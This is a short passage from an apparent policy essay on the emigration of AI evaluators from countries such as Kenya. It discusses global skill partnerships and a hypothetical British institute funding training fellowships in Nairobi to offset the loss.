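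A recruiting country could also pay to train replacements. Batista and colleagues mention proposals for "global skill partnerships", in which the countries and employers that benefit share the cost of training. They also want governments to run more pilots that expand training and remove barriers to return. If the British institute hired an evaluator from Nairobi, for example, it could fund three 12-week fellowships there for about $81,000, or around two fifths of one top specialist's annual salary. It could also give the new employee a day a week to supervise the fellows, since she might be the only person from Kenya with the skills to do so. No partnership of this kind seems to exist for AI evaluators yet, and the pilots in other fields still need rigorous evaluation.
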